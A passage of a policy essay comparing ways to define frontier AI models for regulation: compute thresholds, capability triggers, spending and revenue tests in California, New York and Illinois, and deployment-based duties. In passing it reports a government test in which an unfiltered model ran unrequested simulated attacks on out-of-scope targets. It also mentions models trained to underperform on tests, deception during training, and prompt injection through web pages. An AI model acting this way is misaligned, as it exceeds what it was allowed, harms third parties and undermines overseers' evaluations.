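A fixed threshold covers more models every year as chips improve and budgets grow. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, projected in *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) that about 10 models would exceed 10^26 FLOP by 2026 and more than 200 by 2030. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast totals for the end of 2028, with 90% confidence intervals:

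| Threshold | Models above it by the end of 2028 |
|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP (EU) | 103 to 306 |
| 10^26 FLOP (US) | 45 to 148 |

Kumar and Manning also expect the number of models added each year to grow. The ranges are wide because the totals depend on how much developers spend and how they divide their computing power among models. Still, even the bottom of the EU range is far more models than a regulator could get to know individually. There would be far fewer firms, since one developer may release several versions of a model in a year.

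A *relative* threshold would limit the number of models covered. Kumar and Manning considered one that covers every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far, and their median forecast was that it would capture 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028. But a developer can't be sure whether its model is covered if competitors keep their training compute secret. A relative threshold also exempts new models just because someone else has trained a bigger one. If a model trained with 10^26 FLOP could help somebody make a pathogen in 2026, an equally capable model will still be able to do so in 2028. Toner and Fist prefer to define the frontier by a fixed level of risk, which is a reason against using a relative threshold here.

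The growing number of covered models is a reason to raise the compute threshold, while distillation and better algorithms are reasons to lower it, because they make small models more capable. In 2028 the 10^25 threshold may cover many models that are far from the frontier and miss small ones that can do what only the largest could do in 2025. Moving the threshold reduces one of these errors but increases the other, so a legislator who wants to reduce both has to measure something besides compute.

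### Ability that comes from elsewhere

Compute thresholds rest on *scaling laws*, regularities that let researchers predict roughly how much a model will improve with more compute and data during pre-training. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) argues that this predictability helped regulators a great deal, because they could foresee which models would be most capable and only a few rich companies could afford to build them. Caputo thought this period might be ending. Developers were reportedly disappointed with their latest large pre-training runs, and useful text was limited. One estimate put the world's stock at about 300 trillion tokens, when leading models were already using about 15 trillion. Progress increasingly came from models that "reason" at length before they answer.

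Bertuzzi's report that tens of models would soon cross the EU threshold suggests that developers continued to do large training runs. But Caputo's argument depends only on the weaker claim that pre-training is no longer the only main source of new abilities, which is much easier to defend.

*Inference compute* is the computation a finished model uses to answer. In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord argues that its effect on regulation depends on where developers use it. Governance through training-compute thresholds could break down if they use it mainly in deployment. If they use it mainly in training, for example by having a model produce reasoning that its successor learns from, the effects are harder to predict and may include a revival of the old scaling trend.

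Training compute does not measure how much compute a model uses once deployed. Producing a token takes about 2 operations per parameter, so the 400-billion-parameter model needs roughly 8 × 10^14 FLOP for an answer of 1,000 tokens and 8 × 10^16 for one of 100,000. The model may solve a problem in the longer answer that it could not solve in the shorter one, but its training compute is 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP in both cases. A customer with a large budget can get better results from the model than the developer did when testing it. Training takes as much compute as about 450 million of the longer answers, so a threshold for inference could not simply reuse the training figure.

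*Reinforcement learning*, a post-training method that rewards good outputs, is different because it changes the model itself. Caputo doubted that Article 51's phrase about computation "used for its training" would cover the new methods unless officials stretched its meaning. His doubt seems too strong for reinforcement learning, because Recital 111 counts activities meant to enhance a model's capabilities before deployment, such as pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. SB 53 expressly counts reinforcement learning and later fine-tuning. Both laws can cover new training methods if developers count computation honestly, but neither covers the computation that customers buy afterwards.

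Caputo's worry about the word "model" is harder to answer. The EU's upper tier applies to models, but much of the danger may come from agents, which combine a model with tools and let it act over many steps. A developer can give an old model new tools without further training. The Commission may consider tools when it designates a model, but the compute presumption depends only on how much computation was used to train it.

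### What counts as training

The formula gives the compute used in one training run, but a project contains many. Developers try different designs, abandon some of them, generate data, and train other models to help with the main one. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommended counting only the end-to-end training of the final model and leaving out discarded branches and repeated computations. Casper and his co-authors think that developers could move much of a project into the exempt activities under that rule.

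Casper and colleagues give the example of DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model whose developer reported direct costs of under $6 million. They point out that the project relied heavily on distillation from R1, a stronger DeepSeek model, and that the figure left out the cost of training R1. They would count everything a developer spends on a project, including teacher models, data generation and failed attempts.

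The choice of counting method can change a model's legal class. The table applies several methods to the two models above, on the assumption that the teacher writes or scores all 15 trillion of the student's training tokens, using 2 operations per parameter for each token.

| What the developer counts | Total FLOP | Above the EU line? | Above the US line? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large model: final run only | 3.6 × 10^25 | Yes | No |
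| Large model: final run and two discarded runs of the same size | 1.08 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes |
| Distilled model: final run only | 2.7 × 10^24 | No | No |
| Distilled model: final run and the teacher's processing | 1.47 × 10^25 | Yes | No |
| Distilled model: all of this and the teacher's original training | 5.07 × 10^25 | Yes | No |

The teacher's processing alone takes 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, enough to put the student above the EU threshold. Recital 111 includes synthetic data generation, so a European regulator has good grounds for counting that processing, at least where the teacher generated the data. The guidelines also keep a smaller variant in the EU's lower tier if the larger model that produced it met that tier's test, as Technology's Legal Edge notes. SB 53 counts compute from the original training run and from a developer's changes to an earlier model. A student that starts from fresh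 parameters is probably not a changed version of its teacher, so it would probably fall outside the law.

Counting everything also creates difficulties. Two failed training runs don't make the third model more dangerous, although they may have taught the developer how to train it. Basic research can help ten later models, and there is no obvious way to divide that compute among them. A developer that pays to query someone else's model may not know how much compute the answers took. Casper and colleagues would accept reasonable estimates and require an itemised report, which officials could audit like a company's accounts.

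They would let developers leave out the cost of resources that others have published for free, partly because nobody can reliably trace it. A small firm could then download the 400-billion-parameter teacher model and count only the cost of its own work. Regulators might still count anything the same developer had published within, say, the previous six months, so that it couldn't release a half-finished model, download it again and start counting from zero.

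The other exception covers work done only to reduce risks to society, such as testing for dangerous abilities or training a model to refuse criminal requests. Without it, a developer near the threshold could avoid regulation by cutting its safety work. But much safety work also makes a model more useful, so a developer would be tempted to count ordinary product improvement as safety work. Casper and colleagues would require the developer to justify each exclusion.

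They also recommend separate thresholds for compute and cost, either of which would bring a model under regulation. A developer that kept one figure low would often raise the other, because synthetic data may be cheap but takes a lot of computation, while data written by human experts takes none but is expensive. The final version of SB 1047 instead required a model to exceed both thresholds, which makes regulation easier to avoid.

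### The threshold as a first filter

Defenders of compute thresholds accept most of these faults but argue that every alternative costs more or comes too late. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* describes compute as a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, an essay written after Governor Newsom questioned such thresholds in 2024, proposes two stages. Developers would test every model above a certain amount of compute for dangerous capabilities, and the government would restrict a model only if the results justified it.

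The best part of this argument is that officials can learn a model's compute before the model exists, whereas they can count its users or observe its effects only once people are using it. A compute threshold also spares start-ups from tests they can't afford. Transformer argues that a rule mandating dangerous-capability tests for every new model would require thousands of evaluations, nearly all of them on harmless models, and leave the market to the largest companies.

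The earlier error-cost example can be adapted to check this. Of its 40 models, 12 were above the threshold, including 4 dangerous ones, and 1 dangerous model was below it. Suppose an accurate test costs t units per model, and developers guard only the models that fail. Testing only the 12 models above the threshold costs 12t, guarding the 4 dangerous ones costs 8, and the missed model causes harm of 30, for a total of 12t + 38. Testing all 40 models costs 40t and guarding the 5 dangerous ones costs 10, for a total of 40t + 10. Using the threshold as a filter is therefore cheaper when t is above 1, which is half the cost of guarding a model. If there were 1,000 models, and all the added ones were harmless and below the threshold, the filter would be cheaper whenever t was above about 0.03. Transformer's case is therefore strong if small models are numerous and almost all harmless, and gets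 weaker as distillation puts dangerous abilities into more of them.

Transformer claims only that compute shows where a new danger will first appear, and leaves open how to deal with the same danger once it reaches smaller models. The essay suggests raising the threshold if a generation of models turns out to be safe, but the reasons for doing so mostly disappear if the tests find something dangerous.

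The defence also justifies less than current laws require. In Transformer's scheme, compute decides only who has to run tests. In the EU, exceeding the compute threshold brings a full set of duties unless the provider rebuts the presumption, and SB 53 makes no exception for a large model that passes every test. A false positive burdens a developer more under these laws than under a scheme that only requires testing, so the laws need a more accurate threshold to be justified.

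### Triggers based on capability

A *capability trigger* attaches a duty to what a model can do, such as finding and exploiting unknown software vulnerabilities. The main definition in the 2023 executive order was a capability trigger, as is the EU's test of high-impact capabilities. This kind of trigger can cover a distilled model no matter how little compute it took, and exclude a huge model that lacks dangerous capabilities.

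The drafter of a capability threshold must choose between a rule and a standard, in Kaplow's terms. If the rule is a required score on a named test, the test may soon become too easy, or developers may train their models to do well or badly on it. A standard such as "high levels of performance" lasts longer. In either case, the developer can't be certain before training whether the model will meet the threshold, and perhaps not for some time afterwards. Recital 111 acknowledges that people may understand a model's capabilities better once it is on the market. Results also depend on how the tester runs the model, because a model that fails when it answers immediately may succeed with better instructions, more time and the right software.

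The most serious objection to a capability trigger is that it can reward a developer for not testing, a problem that Goodin's argument avoids. Suppose two firms have identical models, and the law imposes duties once a developer's tests show that its model could help a novice make a pathogen. One firm hires biologists, tests for months and finds the ability. The other gives its model a short multiple-choice quiz and finds nothing. Only the first firm takes on the expensive duties. Even a firm that wants to test properly will notice that a thorough test can only add to its obligations.

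Better drafting removes part of this incentive. The executive order covered models that had a dangerous ability or that someone "could easily" modify to have it. It covered these models even if the developer didn't know about the ability or had added safeguards against misuse. Under wording like this, both firms' models are covered from the start. But the careless firm still benefits, because without test results nobody else is likely to find out that its model is covered.

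A compute threshold can close much of the remaining gap by making tests compulsory for the largest models. The EU presumption has a similar effect, because a provider above 10^25 FLOP that has not tested its model has no evidence to rebut the presumption and so stays in the upper tier. The provider still has a motive to run weak tests that are likely to find nothing, and to catch them the Commission would need to use its power to evaluate models itself or through outside experts. The exemption for safety work in Casper and colleagues' accounting rules would also help, because testing would no longer push a model towards the threshold.

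Developers of models below the threshold still have an incentive not to test them. The EU Act requires any provider whose model has high-impact capabilities to notify the Commission, even if the model was trained with little compute, but a provider that never ran the tests may not know that it has anything to report. The Commission would then have to identify and designate the model itself. A legislature could narrow this gap by requiring developers to test any model they distil from one above the threshold. Developers know which models they distil from, and the rule would not apply to the thousands of small models made without such distillation. However, it would not cover a small model whose capabilities came from better algorithms or data.

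## Revenue and spending tests that attach duties to a firm

A developer can stay below a compute threshold by distilling a smaller model or counting its training compute differently, but it can't as easily avoid a test based on the company's size. Ball and Ramakrishnan propose that a law on frontier AI apply to companies that spend heavily on AI research, regardless of which models they have, and regulate those companies' risky activities as a whole.

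### The argument for regulating firms

Some dangers would not show up in any test of a model. A developer might guard an important algorithm so badly that a foreign government steals it and trains powerful models of its own. It might hire someone who sabotages its safety systems, or quietly abolish the internal body meant to prevent such sabotage. Lawmakers would struggle to describe in advance the algorithms that developers must protect, and spies might use a list of them to decide what to look for.

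Other dangers come from combining models. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a developer with two models, a very capable agent that has no dangerous knowledge of biology and a much weaker model that does. Each might be fairly safe alone, but together they could help someone make a pathogen. Hundreds of small models working in parallel could be as dangerous as one large model, even if each took little compute to train. And if a developer uses a faulty model to build its successors or to monitor its own security, the fault can spread to everything else the company makes.

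These examples are good reasons to regulate more than models, but they concern what a duty requires more than what triggers it. SB 53 has a compute trigger, yet the framework it requires must cover internal governance, the security of unreleased weights, and risks from the company's own use of its models. The Act's list of security practices still mentions only weights and not algorithms, and a swarm of small models would fall outside the framework if none of them was a frontier model. A legislature could close both gaps while keeping the compute trigger.

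Ball and Ramakrishnan also object to laws that depend on what counts as a "new model". Developers fine-tune old models, combine them and connect them to new software. Requiring a long report after every small change would make little sense, but a definition limited to important changes could soon be out of date. Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead require a covered developer to report at regular intervals on any major new capability or dangerous tendency it had found in any of its systems, and on how it had looked for them. Between reports, the developer would disclose major decisions, without anyone having to settle whether a decision had produced a new model. The same approach works for a *model spec*, a document that describes how a model should behave. A developer could publish one spec for all its public systems or several, as long as an up-to-date spec covered each system.

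Someone would still have to decide which gains in capability are "substantial". Ball and Ramakrishnan accept this but reply that the argument would at least be about the danger itself. SB 53 instead requires a developer to publish a report when it releases a "substantially modified" version of a frontier model, and requires a large developer to explain in its framework how it decides whether a modification is substantial. A smaller frontier developer does not have to publish a framework, so outsiders may never learn how it decides.

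The premise most relevant to the trigger is that firms change more slowly than models. OpenAI released the reasoning model o1 in September 2024, the month Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047. Its smaller version, o1-mini, outperformed many frontier models at mathematics and coding but would almost certainly have fallen below the bill's compute threshold. OpenAI was already one of the best-known companies in the field, and a test based on research spending would not have depended on how it trained its next model.

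Ball and Ramakrishnan contrast AI with medicines, which officials approve one product at a time. A drug company can rarely make a pill more dangerous after shipping it, whereas a bank's carelessness can turn a safe product into a risky one overnight. They think a widely used AI system is more like the bank's product. Attackers keep finding new ways around its safeguards, such as hiding instructions in web pages that an AI agent will read, so its safety depends on continuous monitoring by the company that runs it.

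### A $1 billion spending test

Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample wording for the trigger would cover any person or company that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or that plans to spend that much in the current one. It defines this research as work to train advanced models on extensive and diverse data, with the express or foreseeable aim of enabling them to do a wide range of intellectual tasks about as well as a typical person or better. Because planned spending counts, the law could apply to a fast-growing laboratory before it finished its first large model.

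The figure is an illustration. Legislators could choose another amount, count only spending on compute, or combine the two measures. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect any spending test to need fewer updates than a compute threshold, and they think legislators without technical training could more easily tell when an update was needed. A high figure would also exempt start-ups and let officials concentrate on a few companies.

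Critics of compute thresholds say it is hard to decide what counts as training, but a spending test has its own accounting problems. Suppose a laboratory spends $600 million a year on salaries and electricity and buys $2 billion of chips that will last five years. If the whole purchase counts at once, it has spent $2.6 billion that year. If the cost is spread evenly over five years, it has spent $1 billion and falls outside a test that applies only above that amount. If half the chips serve customers instead of researchers, a test of research spending would count even less. Accountants have much longer experience with such questions than anyone has with counting FLOP, but legislators would still have to settle them in the statute.

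The sample wording also makes it too easy for companies to leave the regulated class. A developer that stopped its research but kept selling access to a dangerous model would leave the class after one full calendar year. Under SB 53, by contrast, a company that has trained a frontier model remains a frontier developer, though it can lose its status as a large frontier developer if its revenue falls. A spending test would work better if a company stayed in the class for as long as anyone was using the models it made while covered.

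Their hybrid avoids this problem by combining a model trigger with firm-wide duties. It could apply to any developer that has trained a model with 10^26 FLOP or spent at least $100 million on compute for one. Legislators could instead require both a large model and high annual spending, but this would exempt a company that had only one.

### The California Report's objections

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which came out three weeks before Ball and Ramakrishnan's paper, is much less favourable to tests based on the firm. It illustrates its four kinds of threshold with examples from other areas of law:

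| What the threshold measures | Example from another field | The report's view for AI |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | Businesses with ten or fewer employees are partly exempt from keeping records of workplace injuries | Generally undesirable in a generic form |
| The cost of the model | Factories need a permit if they could emit 100 or 250 tons of a pollutant a year, depending on the industry | Training compute should not be the only test, and may work best as a first filter |
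| The model's properties | Children's products may contain no more than 100 parts per million of lead | Promising, but people must first agree on which tests to trust |
| The model's impact | Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU face extra scrutiny | Promising, but a developer may not know who uses its model, especially if the weights are public |

The report generally advises legislators to choose a threshold that matches the law's purpose. A legislator who wants to protect start-ups might use revenue or headcount, and one who wants to prevent cyberattacks might test what models can do. The legislator should then check how early a developer can know the figure, how hard it is to measure, and whether outsiders can verify it. The report cites an earlier New York AI policy that let regulated parties decide whether it applied to them, and many then took no visible steps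 to comply.

The paper's main evidence against developer-level tests is DeepSeek, a small Chinese company whose models have been very influential. Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI may also look small by conventional measures such as headcount. A test of company size could therefore miss important developers while covering a large, established firm that is only experimenting with AI.

Much of this criticism does not apply to Ball and Ramakrishnan's trigger. The report warns against "customary" measures that ignore the specifics of the AI industry, and spending on general-purpose AI research is not such a measure. A supermarket chain with $50 billion in revenue and a small AI team would spend far less on that research than the $1 billion threshold. DeepSeek is a better counterexample, because a company can become important quickly, and if its methods are cheap enough, it may do so before its spending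 reaches the threshold.

### The tests in California, New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025 with a spending test. This first version, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), defined a frontier model as one that used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million in compute. It also covered a model distilled from one of these if the distilled model's own compute cost more than $5 million. All the Act's duties fell on "large developers", which had trained at least one frontier model and spent more than $100 million in total on compute for training such models.

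The distillation clause mostly affected companies that had already paid for a large model, and had little effect on small firms. A company that spent $6 million distilling a competitor's model would have had a frontier model, but it would not have been a large developer until its total spending on frontier models passed $100 million, which would have taken 17 such models.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act on December 19, 2025, on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. In a memorandum quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected that the Act would impose broad duties on large-scale models "without adequate specificity". She signed the amendments on March 27, 2026, and the law takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The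 amendments replaced the spending test with California's two tiers, as MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* explains, and removed the distillation clause.

Illinois then adopted the same tiers in Senate Bill 315, which Governor J.B. Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026. The thresholds are 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*.

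| Law | Which models count | Which firms owe the full duties |
|---|---|---|
| RAISE Act, 2025 version | Above 10^26 operations and $100 million in compute costs, or distilled from such a model for more than $5 million | Those that have spent more than $100 million in total on compute for frontier models |
| SB 53, amended RAISE Act and SB 315 | Above 10^26 operations | Frontier developers that, with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year |

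The amendments to New York's law reduced the duties of some developers and extended duties to others. A developer with no revenue that spent $300 million training a single model would have owed every duty under the first version, but now owes only the lighter ones. A developer that trained a model with more than 10^26 operations for $80 million would have owed nothing under the first version, but now owes the lighter duties.

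The next table shows how the states divide the main duties between the tiers. Its sources are the text of SB 53 in AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies; the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as amended; and the engrossed (Senate-passed) version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

| Duty | Who owes it | Where |
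|---|---|---|
| Publish basic facts about a new model when releasing it | Every frontier developer | All three states |
| Report critical safety incidents | Every frontier developer | All three states |
| Make no misleading statements about catastrophic risk | Every frontier developer | All three states |
| Refrain from retaliating against whistleblowers on the risk staff | Every frontier developer | California |
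| Write, publish and follow a safety framework | Large frontier developers | All three states |
| Publish summaries of risk assessments for a new model | Large frontier developers | All three states |
| Send officials regular summaries of risks from internal use | Large frontier developers | All three states |
| File a disclosure statement and pay a fee | Large frontier developers | New York and Illinois |
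| Hire an independent auditor every year | Large frontier developers | Illinois, from 2028 |

California allows 15 days to report an incident, while New York allows 72 hours, as does Illinois according to the Illinois Senate GOP's *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026). All three shorten the deadline to 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* notes that Illinois also protects whistleblowers, and highlights the annual audit as a difference from the other two laws. Under Illinois's engrossed bill, the auditor and developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the audit's result.

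A serious weakness of the lighter tier in California and New York is that civil penalties apply only to large frontier developers. A smaller developer that fails to report an incident breaks the law but faces no civil penalty under either Act. Whistleblowers can still sue in California, but New York's amended Act creates no private right to sue over violations. Whether smaller developers comply therefore depends heavily on their own willingness.

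By January 1, 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the law's definitions. It has to consider whether a developer can tell before training that the law will apply, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the answer, much as the California Report advised. Maldonado points out in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* that the European Commission can amend the EU's threshold, whereas the Department can only recommend changes.

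### Three invented firms

Suppose that three unrelated companies offer their models in both California and the EU.

| | Firm A | Firm B | Firm C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue last year | $2 billion | None | $2 billion |
| AI research spending last year | $3 billion | $1.5 billion | $50 million |
| Training compute of its main model | 3 × 10^26 FLOP | 2 × 10^26 FLOP | 5 × 10^24 FLOP (distilled and highly capable) |
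| SB 53 | Large frontier developer | Frontier developer, with lighter duties | No duties |
| $1 billion spending test | Covered | Covered | Not covered |
| EU AI Act | Upper tier, unless it rebuts the presumption | Upper tier, unless it rebuts the presumption | Lower tier, unless the model has high-impact capabilities or the Commission designates it |

All three tests cover A. SB 53 and the spending test give different results for B, which has trained a model with twice the compute of California's threshold but has sold nothing. Under SB 53, B must publish a few facts when it releases the model and report serious incidents, but it doesn't need a safety framework or a plan for dealing with dangerous capabilities. If B starts selling access and earns $600 million in a year, it becomes a large frontier developer on the first day of the next year. The spending test would have applied as soon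 as B planned to spend $1.5 billion on research.

If B had instead divided the same money among many models, each trained with 9 × 10^25 FLOP, it would have no duties under SB 53, despite having the same staff and secrets and nearly the same ability to train a larger model. The spending test would still cover it, and the EU would presume that each of its models was in the upper tier. This case supports Ball and Ramakrishnan's position, since B's algorithms would still be worth stealing even though no single training run crossed SB 53's threshold.

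C's revenue makes no difference under SB 53, since its model is below the compute threshold. New York's 2025 version probably wouldn't have covered C either, unless C's spending on frontier models in earlier years had brought its total above $100 million. The EU could put C's model in the upper tier by designating it. Just over 5 × 10^24 FLOP of synthetic data generation would also put the model there, if that work counts towards its total. But unless C came forward, the Commission would first have to notice the model.

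### Split firms and firms without revenue

A company might split itself up to avoid a duty that depends on its size. Firm A could divide its $3 billion of research among four subsidiaries that each spent $750 million, and the $1 billion test, read literally, would cover none of them. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators have dealt with this tactic in other fields. A court can "pierce the corporate veil" and hold owners responsible for a company they have used to shield themselves. Bankruptcy courts can pool the assets of related companies, labour law can treat closely integrated businesses as one employer, and banking regulators look for common control. They add that an attempt at evasion would be obvious because so few companies work at the frontier.

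All three states deal with the problem in the statute, which is safer than leaving it to the courts. They count the revenue of every company that controls the developer, is controlled by it, or has the same owner. If A moved its laboratory into a subsidiary with no sales, the subsidiary would still be a large frontier developer. New York and Illinois also define a "person" to include a group acting in concert, which should prevent two related companies from splitting a training run and claiming that neither had passed the compute threshold.

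It is less clear whether a developer's investors count as its affiliates. SB 53's test is control, which the Act does not define. Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* suggests that affiliates may include major investors, in which case B would become a large frontier developer as soon as a rich technology company bought a big enough stake. But many large shareholders do not control the companies they invest in, and a 30% shareholder with a veto over major decisions might or might not count.

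If investors do not count, B remains the clearest case where the revenue test fails. SB 53's findings mention avoiding burdens on "smaller companies behind the frontier", but B is neither small nor behind the frontier, and a safety framework would cost it a tiny fraction of $1.5 billion. The Act also directs the Department of Technology to keep the definition of a large frontier developer aimed at "well-resourced" companies, and B is plainly well-resourced.

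Revenue has some advantages as a test because companies already calculate it, outsiders can often check it, and a company with no sales may have few users to harm. The last point is weak for frontier AI, because a company can give its model away or use it internally. The simplest fix would be to treat a frontier developer as large if it exceeded either a revenue or a spending threshold. B would then owe the full duties, and start-ups with modest sales and budgets would still owe only the lighter ones. The FRONTIER Act also uses tiers based on spending.

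### Foreign developers and the spread of dangerous capabilities

The state laws can apply to developers based abroad. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reads all three as covering any developer whose models are accessible to users in the state. New York's Act applies to frontier models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York. The Attorney General might struggle to collect a penalty from a company with no staff or property in the United States, but that difficulty is the same whether compute or spending triggers the duties.

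When a foreign developer publishes its model's weights, an official can check a compute trigger more easily than a spending trigger. Anyone with the weights can count the parameters and test what the model can do. With a credible figure for the amount of training data, an official can also estimate the compute. But no one can work out the company's research budget from the weights, and a private company abroad may publish no accounts. A spending test is therefore a poor way to identify foreign developers of open-weight models. The California Report's example of DeepSeek is most relevant to these developers.

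Firm-wide duties also do not cover copies of weights that are already public. A company that downloads a foreign model and offers it to American customers would probably not be a frontier developer under SB 53, because the definition requires that the developer itself has used, or intends to use, the necessary compute. Firm-wide duties on American companies might still help indirectly, because better security would make their algorithms harder for a foreign competitor to steal.

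Ball and Ramakrishnan worry more about the objection that dangerous capabilities could spread to small firms than about the objection that companies could split up. If models well behind the frontier could help many people make biological weapons, regulating the biggest spenders would not be enough. They argue that it would still be necessary, because the most advanced systems would pose new dangers, such as sophisticated deception during training, or make familiar ones worse. This is a fair defence of duties for large firms, but it does not address C.

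California's legislators left the same gap, acknowledging in SB 53's findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risks and that the state may then need more legislation. Waiting is reasonable if dangerous capabilities appear first at large companies and take years to spread, because those companies' reports would give legislators some warning. It is much less reasonable if a company like C can distil a new capability within months. Maldonado would have Congress direct the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation to write a definition based on capabilities and update it regularly. That definition could cover C, but officials would still have to find C and test its model.

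Rules for the large companies could also slow the spread. If C buys access to A's model to distil it, A can detect the unusually large number of queries and cut C off. A regulator with authority over A as a whole could require it to watch for this, although the requirement would be useless if A had published the model's weights.

Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they have no very good answer for the remaining firms. If only a manageable number could build a certain kind of dangerous system, a separate law could regulate those firms as entities, but Ball and Ramakrishnan doubt the number would stay manageable for long. Strict limits on who may possess or use powerful models would threaten personal liberty, and might not work without close cooperation between countries. They are most confident in supporting heavy public investment in protecting critical infrastructure from AI-enabled attacks, partly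 by deploying frontier models in its defence.

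## Duties that begin with a decision to deploy

Tests based on revenue or spending miss Firm C, the company with a small research budget and a dangerous distilled model. A duty triggered by a decision to deploy could apply to Firm C on the day it offered that model to customers, whatever the company's size. Legislators would have to define which decisions trigger the duty.

### Seven decisions that can trigger a duty

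Developers make at least seven kinds of decisions that put a model into use or keep it in use. These decisions differ in how much the developer knows at the time and in whether the developer can reverse them.

| Decision | What the developer knows | Whether it can reverse the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Release to the public through its own service | Its test results, but not what millions of users will try | Yes, by withdrawing access |
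| Limited access | Its test results and who the users are | Yes, and fewer customers will depend on the model |
| Publishing the weights | How the published version performs, but not the versions other people will make from it | No |
| Internal deployment | Who uses the model, for what, and with which safeguards | Yes, but the code and models it helped to make remain |
| Adding tools | How the model behaved without them | Yes, but not the payments or messages the model has already sent |
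| Weakening a safeguard | What the safeguard has been blocking, if the developer kept records | Yes, for future requests |
| Continuing after a warning | The particular danger in the warning | Yes, on any day, unless the weights are public |

A developer should want more evidence before making a decision it can't reverse. Suppose a model has a weakness that no test found, and people exploit it to do 1 unit of harm a week. If the developer runs the model on its own servers and notices after three weeks, it can withdraw the model and the harm stops at about 3 units. If it has published the weights, people can keep running their copies, and two years of use would do more than 100 units of harm. The same test results might therefore justify a hosted release but not publication of the weights.

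The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would have required developers to be able to shut down every copy of a covered model under their control, but not copies that other people had downloaded. Developers would also have had to consider whether a shutdown would disrupt critical infrastructure. Even a model that the developer hosts becomes hard to withdraw once hospitals and power companies rely on it.

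The gap between what the developer knows and what outsiders know is widest for internal deployment. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, point out that companies often use in-house "helpful-only" versions of their models that comply with any request. Staff may also let a model change the company's code, start training runs or direct other AI systems. The internal version can therefore be more dangerous than the one on sale.

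Giving a model new tools makes earlier tests of it less informative. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* explains that the user of an AI agent sets the goal and the agent works out the means. Those means can include recruiting other AI systems or making payments. A developer that has tested a model only in a chat window knows little about how it will act when it has access to a bank account.

Keeping a model deployed after a warning is easy to overlook as a decision because the developer does nothing new. But the developer now knows of a specific risk, so it has the least excuse for not acting. A law that attaches duties only to new releases does not require the developer to respond to the warning.

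### One model with different safeguards

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 on September 1, 2026, according to 9to5Mac's *Anthropic upgrades Claude with new Fable 5.1 model, details here*. Mythos 5.1 is reportedly the same model with different safeguards. If so, the two share a developer and the same training compute, so any test based on model size or company size puts them in the same class. Their risks differ because Anthropic chose different safeguards for each.

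Anthropic's assessment of the previous pair suggests how much that decision can matter. *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* (June 2026) says that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", although Anthropic judged that the model had not crossed the company's threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons.

OpenAI has divided access to GPT-6 Astra in a similar way. Its *Path to Astra* (September 2026) describes Astra as the company's first model at the "Critical" level of cyber capability. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026), the publicly released version refuses advanced cyber requests. Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (September 2026) that only a small group of testers would get the full capabilities.

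The UK's AI Security Institute tested a pre-release version of Astra with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off. In 29.2% of runs, the model completed a simulated attack that nobody had requested, on targets outside the scope of the test (The Next Web, *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests*, September 2026). This is strong evidence about the danger of giving someone the unfiltered model, but much weaker evidence about selling the filtered one.

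The risk can change greatly with the deployment decision, even when the model stays the same. In a hypothetical case, 10,000 people would misuse a model if they had access, and its safeguards stop 99% of them, which leaves 100 who succeed. If the developer instead offered a version without safeguards to 200 vetted users, and 1% of them were malicious, there would be two malicious users.

| Deployment | Malicious users with access | Malicious users who get dangerous help |
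|---|---|---|
| Public, with safeguards | 10,000 | 100 |
| Vetted users only, without safeguards | 2 | 2 |
| Public, without safeguards | 10,000 | 10,000 |

The version without safeguards helps the fewest malicious users if access stays restricted, and the most if it doesn't. The number of malicious users helped is only a rough guide to harm, since two government hackers might do more damage than 100 amateurs.

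The comparison shows that the danger of a deployment does not depend on model size alone. Size still matters, because a model too weak to help an attacker would be harmless in all three rows.

Frazier and Reddie (2025), in *Why Context, Not Compute, is the Key to AI Governance*, make a broader version of the argument through an analogy with vehicles. A careful driver taking a large Ford pickup down a narrow street at 10 mph poses less danger than a teenager driving a small Fiat at 90 mph, and the same speed limits apply to both. But traffic law also takes size into account by requiring a special licence to drive a 40-ton lorry. Frazier and Reddie add that a small system in a sensitive setting may do more harm than a large model "confined to a research lab", though this assumes that the lab can confine it.

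### SB 1047 and its veto

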